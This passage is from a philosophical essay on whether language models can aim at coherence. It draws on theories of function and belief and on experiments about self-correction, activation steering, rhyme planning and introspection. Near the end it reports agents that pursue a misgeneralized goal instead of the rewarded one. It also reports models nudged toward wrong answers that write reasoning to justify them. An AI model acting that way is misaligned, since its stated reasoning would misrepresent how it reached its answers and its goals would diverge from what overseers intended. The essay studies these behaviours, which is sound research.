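where the average on the right is over reports the model writes. For a consistent report, the term on the right is the ordinary supervised update, and for any other report it is zero. If the two students start with the same weights and train on the same 70 reports, they will end up the same, whoever wrote the reports. Yet on Butlin's theory the student that wrote its own is on the way to being an agent, and the other is a mimic.

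The two students begin to differ if training continues. The student that writes its own reports now begins 77% of them with a list. If lists help as much as before, about 88% of the consistent reports in the next round will begin with one. A student that keeps training on the teacher's 70 reports stays at 77%. Butlin's distinction is therefore well founded for learning over many rounds, but after a single round it depends only on who wrote the text.

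Predicting the teacher might also lead the student to develop something more like an aim. To match a teacher that chooses its words to keep a report consistent, the student might learn to compare possible sentences and pick the one most consistent with the rest. Butlin would probably not count this as agency because the comparison, like a base model's looking ahead, is only a means of predicting the next word. That seems too strict, since natural selection favoured hunger because it helped animals leave offspring, yet a hungry animal seeks food. Training that rewards only matching could likewise produce a system that seeks consistency.

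### Rewards that come later

Developers may later train a student on its own rewards. An imperfect mimic playing the game with the key might choose the key in 90% of games, for a score of 10, and the coin in 10%, for a score of 4. Its average score is 9.4. Choosing the key is 0.6 better than average and choosing the coin is 5.4 worse, so training makes the key more likely. From then on, the mimic's own results are part of the reason it takes the key. On Butlin's view, the mimic is then gradually becoming an agent, and Shea's theory also allows functions to build up in this way.

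A perfect mimic is more puzzling. It takes the key and scores 10 every time, so no game is better or worse than average, and no weight changes. Its history now includes rewards, but the network is the same as before. A defender of history can say that the rewards still matter, because they would have corrected any stray change that made the mimic start taking the coin. A person can also become a sister without changing, when her parents have another child. A new history may likewise be enough to give the network a function. It is harder to accept that an afternoon of training that changed nothing in the network could make it an agent if it wasn't one already.

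### Files with the same weights

Developers usually run a model from copies of its weights file. Butlin's claims about agency apply to particular running systems, not the algorithms they run. If a company puts a reward-trained model on a thousand computers, none of those systems went through the training itself. It would be strange to deny that they are agents if the original was one, so a system must be able to get the right history by being copied.

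If a copied file can have a goal, it is less clear why a mimic can't. The usefulness of taking the key affected the copy only through the file's origin, and the mimic only through the origin of its data. Butlin could reply that an exact copy preserves the explanation of every weight. A weight in the copy is 1.39 because that value led to higher rewards, whereas a weight in the mimic has its value because that helped it match the record. This is a good reason to say that their parts have different functions. It is a weaker reason to say that only the copy, as a whole system, has a goal, since both systems take the key because someone or something found that it leads to the door.

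Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a third file with the same weights. This would be a digital Swampman, and on Millikan's view its parts would have no functions. Shea's solution relies on the replica soon starting to learn, so it doesn't work for a file whose weights never change. People might keep the file because it writes consistent reports, and one could argue that their choice is a kind of selection. If they then mixed up the three files, they couldn't tell which was which by testing them.

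### What history adds

A model's weights, its input and any random numbers used to choose tokens determine what it writes next, so also knowing its history wouldn't improve the prediction. Some philosophers conclude that scientists should classify things only by their present causal powers, which would put Davidson's beliefs in the same category as Swampman's corresponding states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that biologists don't do this. Classifying kidneys by what they can do now would exclude the kidneys of people on dialysis, although doctors treat those patients because their kidneys have failed.

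History helps determine what counts as failure. Suppose a model contradicts itself in 5% of its reports. Those reports are as much a part of its present behaviour as the other 95%. They are failures if training rewarded consistency, but the other 95% might be the failures if training rewarded the model for playing a forgetful character. Millikan makes a similar point about Swampman's thoughts. The replica would recognise Davidson's wife, which might suggest that its thoughts are about her, but it wouldn't recognise her in a good disguise and would mistake a lookalike for her. Millikan argues that setting those situations aside as abnormal requires a history that determines what is normal.

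Role functions and deployment functions don't require a history of selection, but they depend on which ability someone wants to explain or on what users want. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests another option. It calls a thing "historically optimized" if some process optimised it, and "structurally optimized" if supposing that it serves a purpose explains its present structure well. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. A drawback of relying on structure alone, according to the post, is that gas particles that drifted into the shape of "1+1=2" would then mean something. This problem is easier to avoid for aims, because a system with an aim should keep returning to its target when something pushes it off course, whereas the gas disperses a moment later.

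Whether history matters depends on what someone means by calling consistency a model's aim. They may mean that the model fails by its own standard when it contradicts itself, as Velleman's theory requires. Something must then set that standard, and a history of selection is one thing that can. The claim that a model lists costs first *because* doing so makes its reports consistent also depends on history if it is meant to explain how the habit arose.

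But people who talk about a system's aims often only want to know what it will do. A company deciding whether to let an agent change its accounts needs to know whether the agent will keep them consistent, even when a shortcut is available. The answer would be the same for all three identical files. For this purpose, an aim can be just a reliable pattern in present behaviour, which a mimic can also have.

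Even when two models behave alike, their histories can be useful evidence, because nobody can test a model in every situation. Suppose a small student model is trained on the outputs of a larger teacher. If the teacher rarely contradicts itself, its outputs contain few corrections for the student to learn from, yet the student may contradict itself more often because it is smaller. A company that knows its model was trained this way therefore has a reason to test how the model recovers from mistakes, even if it has matched its teacher on everything so far.

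## Whether an aim must be represented

A person who rereads a report to check that it is consistent has consistency in mind. Training could make a model keep its reports consistent without the model having any internal state that represents consistency. Whether that model aims at consistency depends on whether an aim must be represented. Philosophers have discussed this question mostly in connection with belief, because many of them say that beliefs aim at truth even though believers seldom have truth in mind.

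### How a belief can aim at truth

Velleman uses "acceptance" for any attitude of regarding something as true. Believing, supposing and imagining are all ways of accepting something. A child pretending to be an elephant may treat a chair as a pail of water and stretch out her "trunk" to drink from it, much as she would if she believed the pail were there. Velleman therefore thinks an attitude is a belief because of its aim, which is to accept something only if it is true, and not because of the behaviour it leads to.

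Velleman allows this aim to work either through an intention or through a system that evolution, education or training designed to keep out falsehoods. He needs the second option because, as *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* explains, people form most of their beliefs automatically. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain doesn't first resolve to accept that it is raining only if it is. If the aim required an intention, most beliefs would lack it and so wouldn't count as beliefs by Velleman's definition.

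The system that regulates a belief for truth doesn't need full control over it. Evolution may have made people too quick to see predators, and upbringing may have taught them to overestimate their own popularity. Velleman argues that such convictions are still beliefs if they also respond, however imperfectly, to signs of the truth. Similarly, a model that tends to agree with its users could still have something in it that regulates its answers for truth.

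Because training is on Velleman's list, a model could in principle aim at truth without intending to and without any internal state that represents truth. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) considers which kinds of training would produce such an aim. Someone who believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake if they aren't, but someone who only imagines it is not. A base model's internal states are more like imagining, even if they represent the world. Their function is to help predict text, and if a simplified, false picture of the world did that best, the network would be working as it should.

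Hofweber and colleagues argue that training for truthfulness changes this, because it selects internal states for helping the model give true answers. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, as might pre-training it on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough. They admit that raters can only reward answers they believe to be true.

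Hofweber and colleagues then argue that a system that aims at truth should be coherent. People's beliefs should be consistent because the world they are trying to represent contains no contradictions. A base model learns from text that contains many contradictions, so there is no reason to demand that the model be consistent. But once a model's internal states aim at truth, two contradictory states cannot both achieve that aim.

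A model could therefore be subject to a standard of consistency even if nobody had rewarded consistency and nothing in the model represented it. But this standard applies to the model's beliefs, not directly to its text, and a model can be subject to it without working toward it. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply, with an irrational person, who falls short of them. A model that never did anything about its contradictions would be like the irrational person, and it would be odd to say it aimed at coherence.

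### Whether belief has a goal at all

Rosen gives two counterexamples to Velleman. In the first, a history teacher asks a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil tries to imagine only what really happened, but imagining it isn't believing it. The second concerns systems that evolution designed. Natural selection shaped vision so that things are mostly as they look, but how something looks to a person is not yet a belief. Two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

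One could reply that the pupil only forms mental pictures and doesn't accept anything in Velleman's sense. Even if the examples succeed, they show that something can aim at truth without being a belief, which is a problem for Velleman's definition of belief but not for his account of how an aim can be present. A model trained to write historically accurate fiction might, like the pupil, aim at accuracy without believing anything it wrote.

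Velleman later changed his mind about what a truth-tracking system can explain. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) agree that belief cannot require a literal goal, since perception produces many beliefs without the believer pursuing anything, and that a mechanism that tracks the truth is enough. But they deny that the mechanism makes truth the standard of correctness for belief. Reaching a goal counts as success, whereas the way a mechanism regulates something doesn't necessarily determine how that thing ought to turn out. A body, for example, may regulate its blood pressure around a level that is far too high. They conclude that the concept of belief includes the standard of truth as a separate element.

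Shah and Velleman draw their evidence from deliberation. Someone who wonders whether to believe that a politician took bribes can settle the matter only by asking whether the politician took them, not whether the belief would be comforting. Yet wishful thinking does influence beliefs when people aren't deliberating. A truth-tracking mechanism that left room for this influence would be too weak to explain why only truth matters in deliberation. Shah and Velleman therefore hold that people who deliberate about what to believe apply a standard of truth because they are using the concept of belief.

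On this account, a mechanism can regulate everyday beliefs without representing anything as a goal, but deliberation requires some grasp of the standard. A model that kept its text consistent through a mechanism would be regulated in the same way as everyday beliefs. To deliberate, it would also have to consider whether to make a claim and decide by applying a standard to its own claims.

A selected function partly answers Shah and Velleman. Regulation is only what a mechanism does now, but a history of selection can determine what counts as a failure. Bird (2019) takes this approach to belief, tracing its norms of correctness to the function of the systems that produce beliefs. Shah and Velleman may want more, because a function determines when a system has failed, not what a thinker ought to believe. But a function is enough for a model's contradictions to count as failures.

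Owens (2003) raises a different objection in *Does Belief Have an Aim?*, that people don't treat truth in belief as they treat their purposes. He compares believing with guessing. Suppose a quiz master offers a million dollars for correctly answering whether the world's population exceeds a certain number. A contestant with no idea should guess, since at even odds a guess is worth half a million dollars on average. The contestant aims at the truth in guessing, but weighs that aim against the risk of error and the value of the prize. No prize, however large, would make it reasonable to *believe* the answer on so little evidence.

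The aim of guessing also limits what people can guess. Someone who knows they are much shorter than seven feet can't sincerely guess that they are seven feet tall, even for a million dollars, though they can say the words. In the same way, nobody can shoot at a goal by deliberately sending the ball into the stands. But people can usually make themselves guess, though not believe, by reflecting that it is time to answer. Owens concludes that truth is the standard of correctness for belief and not its goal.

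According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, some philosophers reply that people do weigh the aim of belief against other aims. Shah and Velleman reply that guessing is an act and belief is a state, so people would be expected to control them differently. That difference explains why nobody can believe on demand, but not why the size of the prize does not affect what it is reasonable to believe.

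Writing a report is an act, so consistency in a report could be a purpose even if truth in belief is not. We would then expect the writer to weigh it against other purposes. For example, a model might let a small inconsistency stand in a hurried draft but not in a final version. Consistency couldn't be the model's only purpose, since the model could achieve it by writing nothing. Owens makes the same point about belief, noting that someone who wanted only to avoid error could do so by believing nothing.

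Finding a contradiction also doesn't settle what to do about it. Owens thinks it may be reasonable to keep several inconsistent beliefs for now when the evidence doesn't show which is false. A model that finds conflicting figures in a company's accounts, and can't tell which is wrong, might do better to report both than to delete one. Its report would mention a contradiction without itself being incoherent.

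In *What's in an Aim?*, Singh questions what it could mean for a belief or an action to have an aim. A goal is a state of a person, so a belief cannot have one. Singh thinks philosophers who treat constitutive aims as goals have confused what agents aim at with the standards that apply to their attitudes. For instance, fear is mistaken if its object isn't dangerous, but most fears don't come from trying to avoid danger.

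Singh proposes instead that an attitude has a constitutive aim when it involves a commitment. On this view, to fear a dog is to represent it as dangerous and to commit oneself to its being dangerous, which makes danger the standard for the fear. (Singh excludes simple fight-or-flight reactions.) Likewise, to believe something is to represent it as true and to commit oneself to its truth. The fearful person must represent the dog as dangerous, but need not represent any end that they are pursuing. Singh understands commitment as an act of will, and it is hard to say what would count as one in a language model.

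The distinction between agents and attitudes is useful even without Singh's theory of commitment. A report can be incoherent whoever or whatever wrote it, just as a belief can be false. Whether the writer was trying to make it coherent is a separate question.

### An aim that moves the agent

In Velleman's original account of belief, a system that filters out falsehoods can be enough for an aim at truth, but his theory of action requires a motive. In a passage that Singh quotes, Velleman describes the aim of action as "an inclination without which a person is not an agent at all". An inclination can be strong or weak, and it can compete with others. For example, the doctoral student tempted to finish a pointless thesis may want both a satisfying end to the story and an easier life. This inclination interacts with a person's other motives as purposes do, so Owens's objection doesn't apply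 to action.

Velleman doesn't require people to represent this inclination as an end either. The philosopher Galen Strawson reports having no sense of his life as a story, after almost 20 years of looking for one. Dave Ward thinks Velleman can accept this report. Without ever thinking of his life as a story, Strawson might still feel drawn to finish projects because abandoning them leaves something emotionally unresolved. But a drive that its owner never notices may be impossible to disprove. To be more than a way of talking, the drive must affect what people do, such as which projects they finish.

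Self-intelligibility does require an agent to represent some things, since its actions make sense to it only if they fit its view of itself. Gilbert, the robot that went for batteries because it had announced that it would, stored a representation of what it was going to do, but it didn't also need to represent making sense to itself as a goal. Textual coherence requires even less, because a mechanism that prevents contradictions needs only some record of what the text has already claimed.

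### What a representation would add

A heart has a selected function, and a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, but neither seems to aim at anything. This is one reason to think that aims must be represented, since otherwise we might have to grant aims to both. But Butlin excludes both by requiring learning and sensitivity to what an output makes possible later, so representation isn't the only thing they could be missing.

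A better argument comes from how a model chooses its means. Suppose a model finds that the fourth paragraph of its report on a company contradicts the first. It could correct either paragraph, or add a note explaining that the company had changed its accounting method. The wording of these repairs would have little in common, but each could make the report consistent. If the model regularly found a repair that worked, even in situations unlike its training, a natural explanation would be that some internal state represents a consistent report and helps select the repair.

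Philosophers say that a state of this kind has directive content. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the idea with a list of groceries. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. The shopping list is directive and the inventory is descriptive. Millikan thinks some representations are both at once. A standard example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there.

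A directive state can be defined by its function, which is to bring about what it stands for. It is satisfied or unsatisfied, rather than true or false like a descriptive representation. But this definition doesn't explain what makes a state stand for anything, and if having the function of producing an effect were enough, far too many states would qualify. The heart's contractions have the function of distributing oxygen, yet it would be strange to call them an instruction to the blood. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls states like this triggers. Another example is the firing of a nerve cell in the spinal cord, which makes a muscle contract but doesn't represent a command to contract.

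On Zina Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it helps bring about an outcome in a way that isn't tied to any particular behaviour. Citing a representation is meant to explain how a system reaches the same result when conditions change. The component from the earlier worked example, which adds to the log-odds of the consistent word, would be a trigger rather than a representation because it always makes the same contribution. A state that represented consistency as a goal would have to lead to different behaviour in different cases, such as rereading the accounts, changing a figure or adding a note.

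Ward counts desires and intentions as directive representations, but lists biological drives among the states whose status is less clear. Velleman's drive toward self-understanding may or may not be a directive representation. If it only made people uneasy whenever their behaviour stopped making sense, it might be more like a trigger. If it also helped them find different ways to make it make sense again, it would be more like a representation of a goal.

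The main argument against requiring representation is that people and animals often seem to pursue ends they don't represent. Someone who locks the front door from habit usually isn't thinking about burglars. A bird that has learned to turn over leaves is looking for insects, whether or not anything in its brain represents finding them. A defender of representation can reply that the person still has the aim stored. This is plausible for the person, who would probably find another way to secure the house if the lock broke, but less so for the bird if turning over leaves is all it can do.

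Requiring every end to be represented would also lead to a regress. A representation of an end does nothing unless the system uses it properly. If using it properly is another end, the system needs a further representation to guide that use, and so on without limit. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* reports Velleman's similar argument about belief. If believing that it is raining required a separate representation that this belief is true, anyone who believed anything would need infinitely many representations.

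The regress shows that something unrepresented must guide how a system uses its representations, but not that this something is an aim. Someone who thinks aims must be represented could call it machinery and reserve the word "aim" for the ends that the machinery serves.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* that theories of desire divide over the same issue. Dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker hold that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Dennett ascribe a desire when doing so makes good sense of what a system does. Neither theory requires a particular internal structure, so even a simple system that learned from rewards could want things. But representationalists hold that a system must have a suitable internal state to want something.

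### The agent that ran past its coin

These theories give different answers about the agents that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained to play a video game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The obstacles varied from level to level, so the agent had to learn to deal with new ones.

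The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agent missed it less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and the agent would run straight past a coin.

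When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could then find coins anywhere.

Training strengthened the original agent's habit of running right because it led to coins. Getting the coin is therefore the habit's selected function, much as getting food is the function of the frog's snap on Millikan's view. The function is clearer here than in the frog's case because the game rewarded only getting the coin. Reaching the wall accompanied getting the coin, just as the green paint on Sober's balls accompanied their small size. Yet the agent steered toward the end of the level rather than the coin, so the goal it pursued differed from its selected function.

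Langosco and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the agent, which consists of an actor that chooses the moves and a critic whose estimates of future reward help train the actor. They gave the critic images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values to images from the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the end wall.

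To find out whether the actor shared this goal, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor with the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the actor ran on through all 114 times it reached the wall. Its goal therefore seems to have been to move right, which was neither what training rewarded nor what the critic valued most.

These results don't show whether anything in the actor represents moving right. The actor might have a state that represents this end and leads it to jump in one place and pause in another. Or it might have only a strong tendency to press the right-hand key, along with many learned ways of dealing with obstacles. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that the agent contains a learned process that searches for the best way to reach a goal.

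Their definition of goal-directed behaviour doesn't require an internal representation. It compares two probabilities:

P(path | the system pursues some goal) and P(path | the system follows a rule with no goal)

If the first probability is higher on average, the system is acting in a goal-directed way. The researchers tried the definition on simulated paths through a small grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for its goal's former location was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was only about 0.07. The test detects a goal, even a wrong one, from behaviour alone, but the researchers note that it soon becomes too hard to compute in larger settings.

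Another of their experiments is more closely related to coherence. Agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key to earn the most reward. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

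Collecting keys had been a means in training, but the agents now treated it almost as an end. Further training might have corrected this, but nothing did during the test. Similarly, an agent that learned to keep consistent notes because they helped it pass tests might keep tidying them when they no longer helped. It would then be pursuing coherence for no further purpose, although training had favoured it only as a means.

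### Goals written as sentences

In the CoinRun agent, the history of selection is clear but any representation of the goal is hard to find. The opposite is true of language agents. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe them, a program connects a language model to files that record observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. In the virtual town with the Valentine's Day party, for example, the language model wrote each character's plan for the next day, which went into the character's memory and influenced what it did.

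Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a desire in such a system is a sentence in its memory about what the character desires. The sentence about the party does well on Zina Ward's test because it wasn't tied to any one behaviour. It led the character both to invite people and to work their suggestions into the plans. But the sentence was there because the researchers had written it, not because of any history of successful parties, and it meant what it did because they wrote it in English.

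A sentence in a file is not enough to give a system an aim. It would have no effect if the program never passed it to the language model, and even when the model receives it, something must make the model act on it. Adding "You desire to act on your desires" wouldn't help, because the model would have to act on that sentence too. As we would expect from the regress argument, the written goal depends on an unwritten tendency to follow written goals, which the language model acquired in training.

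The theories therefore identify different aims in the two systems:

| What determines the aim | The original CoinRun agent | The party planner |
|---|---|---|
| What training selected for | Getting the coin | Not the party, since the researchers wrote that goal |
| Learning to get more reward or to serve a given goal (Butlin) | Reward, which only the coin brings | Holding the party |
| A pattern in behaviour | Moving right | Holding the party |
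| A representation that guides behaviour | Unknown for the actor; the critic values the end wall | Holding the party |

The first row shows why a selected function is a poor guide to what a system will do in new conditions. Someone who knew only that training had rewarded coins would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The last row shows that a represented aim doesn't have to come from training, although a system may need training to use it.

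Coherence could be a represented aim or a merely functional one. A user might write "Keep the report consistent" in a language agent's memory. If the agent found and repaired contradictions in various ways, both dispositionalists and representationalists could agree that it had this aim. The aim would belong to the whole agent, including its memory, and would probably weaken or disappear if someone deleted the sentence. A model that acquired a merely functional aim in training wouldn't need the sentence. It might even keep correcting contradictions after a user asked for a story with a forgetful narrator.

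A merely functional aim would be harder to identify, because a model could have learned to do something that only usually makes text consistent. Suppose every report in training gave all its figures in thousands of dollars. Repeating an earlier figure would then always agree with it, just as reaching the wall always meant reaching the coin in CoinRun's training levels. Now suppose a new report gives costs of 4,200 in a table in thousands, then restates them in a paragraph in millions. A model that had learned to agree with its earlier claims would write 4.2, while one that had learned to repeat figures would write 4,200, making the costs a thousand times too high.

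If a model got this right, and also handled changes of wording, date and currency, we could reasonably say that it had at least a functional aim at coherence. To show that the aim was also represented, researchers would have to find an internal state that stood for a coherent text, change it, and see whether the model's various ways of avoiding contradiction changed too.

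## What experiments on models show

A model that aims at coherence and one that only predicts text will usually write much the same things, so to tell them apart, researchers need situations where they should behave differently.

| Situation | A model that aims at coherence | A model that only predicts text |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest continuation is a contradiction | Avoids the contradiction | Contradicts itself about as often as people do |
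| The model has just made a slip | Repairs it in whatever way works | Slips again more often, unless writers of such text usually correct themselves |
| Someone alters the state that stands for coherent text | Loses many kinds of repair at once | Has no such state, though other damage can still spoil its predictions |

The last test requires that damage to some internal state remove several different ways of repairing text while leaving the rest of the model's writing intact. A drop in coherence alone isn't enough, since every ability depends on something inside the network.

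Researchers mostly run these experiments on open models, whose internal states they can change. Those models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so a failure may be weak evidence about newer systems.

### Correcting its own errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models treat the same error in a user's message and in their own reply. If a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, the model will probably correct the error. In Tsui's example, when the user only asks the question and the experimenter begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3", the model stops there without correcting it.

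Tsui calls the difference a self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial mistakes to bad steps in long mathematical solutions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

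These models found the errors in the user's message, so they were able to recognize them. If they aimed at coherence, we would expect them to find the same errors in their own text. The result is evidence against such an aim, and imitation explains it well. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning, and in ordinary collections the median answer had none. Models trained on polished answers get few examples of an assistant catching its own mistake.

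Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. A pure predictor should also respond to "Wait", since people who write it are usually about to correct something.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Two of those Tsui tested had learned to reason by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Llama models on 600,000 worked solutions that included corrections, and their blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average than those of the ordinary Llama models. Tsui reduced the blind spot of a small Llama model by 76% with only 5,306 such examples. Nearly all of the examples were about subjects other than mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors. Imitation can therefore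 teach a general habit of self-correction, so the habit alone is not evidence that a model aims at coherence.

Tsui also looked for an internal state that controls correction. A model's activations differ depending on whether an error is in the user's message or in its own reply. Tsui averaged this difference over many examples, then subtracted it while two small models processed errors in their own replies. The models corrected themselves more often, whereas a random change of the same size generally had little effect. This state helps control self-correction, but it seems to represent whose turn it is in the conversation, not whether the text is coherent, so it is not a represented aim at coherence.

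The experiment's design partly explains the size of the blind spot, because models rarely write that 1 + 1 is 3 on their own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognize the rest. A wrong sum is false but doesn't contradict anything earlier in the reply, so the experiments with long solutions come closer to testing coherence.

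### Contradictions in the prompt

All the models in *Self-Correction Bench* had already had some post-training, so it can't show what post-training adds to a base model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, but on a different behaviour. It measures how often they go along with contradictory beliefs expressed in their prompts. Base models mostly did so at least as often as their post-trained versions, as we would expect if pre-training teaches a model to follow its context. But the post-trained version of one model, Qwen3-8B, agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more than the base version. Post-training can teach a model either to hold to its own answers or to agree with its users.

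*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests whether models detect a contradiction placed either before a long chain of reasoning or near the final question. Five models with ordinary instruction training scored zero wherever the contradiction was placed. Two larger ones did almost as badly, and no reasoning model reached the study's threshold of 95%. The four models that allowed a comparison were better at detecting a contradiction near the end.

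Scores of exactly zero are suspicious, given that similar models readily correct a user's arithmetic. The models may have been answering the question as if its premises were sound, as most exam questions require. Still, a model that aimed at coherence should detect a contradiction even when it isn't close by. The results suggest that if these models have a function of detecting contradictions, it is narrow, and they don't support the claim that the models have a general aim at coherence.

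### Pushing a model off its subject

A stricter test disturbs a model continuously while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding numbers to a model's activations to push it toward a topic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They asked for explanations of everyday subjects while boosting an unrelated feature at every token.

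In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

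Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without comment. For the same reason, it can't show whether models recover from a disturbance in different ways.

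The researchers also gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. So the text alone can prompt a correction, as the imitation view predicts.

After a correction, the model often stayed on the subject even though the steering continued, which is harder to explain this way. One explanation is that on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic passage to continue, equal in length to the text that had followed one of its own corrections. The model improved 2.1 times as much after its own corrections as after the supplied passage. The researchers estimate that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery. Prediction might explain some of the rest, since a writer who has just admitted a mistake is likely to be more careful,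 but the result is some evidence that the model regulates its text.

McKenzie and colleagues then identified 26 features that distinguished matching questions and answers from mismatched ones. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of trials and left the quality of first attempts about the same. Setting random features to zero did not reduce restarts. We would expect this selective damage if the model had an internal representation of the aim. But about three-quarters of the restarts remained, and the features are mixed, with about half more active in off-topic text and the rest more active in on-topic text. The features contribute to restarting, but nobody has yet shown that together they represent a coherent answer.

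Fine-tuning a small Llama model on invented examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts succeeded no more often. When Tsui fine-tuned a model of the same size, its answers did improve. This may be because Tsui's model only had to recover from a bad sentence, while the first model was being steered the whole time. The training examples may also explain the difference, so these results don't show that imitation can never teach a model to recover from steering.

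### Planning a rhyme

To choose words for the sake of a later result, a model needs some state that represents that result in advance. Rhyme is a convenient test because a poet often must choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the second line. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended with "rabbit".

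When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In another test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line often changed to suit that word, so one state produced different wording in different poems while leading to the same last word. Zina Ward holds that a directive state must not be tied to a single behaviour. By that standard, this is a fairly good case of a represented end, though the end is a particular word rather than a coherent poem.

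Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose two conditions for hidden planning. A state must cause the model to produce a particular later word or idea, and also to write something that prepares for that word or idea. They tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Only the largest model studied in detail, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off its features for the coming noun made it worse at this, and boosting those features in failed cases helped.

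Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so although the model represented the rhyme in advance, it did little to prepare for it.

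A model's internal state can also carry information about a rhyme without affecting what the model writes. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), tested for this by copying the internal state from one couplet into another with a different rhyme. If the second couplet's rhyme then changes, the model is using the state. They could read the coming rhyme from the internal states of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it by this test. For the other models, being able to read the rhyme from the state would have been poor evidence of a plan.

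None of this refutes the imitation view, because a model may need to plan as poets do in order to predict their writing well. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, much as Butlin does, that pre-training puts little pressure on models to plan for a later word, since the training text supplies "an" before "accountant" even if the model wrongly predicts "a". Reinforcement learning may create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own mistaken "a".

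Models can also plan their reasoning around a wrong answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models toward wrong answers and the models wrote reasoning that justified them. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model stated that answer. Such reasoning may be perfectly coherent, but it justifies a conclusion that the model reached in another way.

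### Words the model did not choose

Planning concerns what a model is about to write, but Velleman's self-intelligibility also requires an agent to have some view of what it is doing. The nearest experiment is in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, replaced the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

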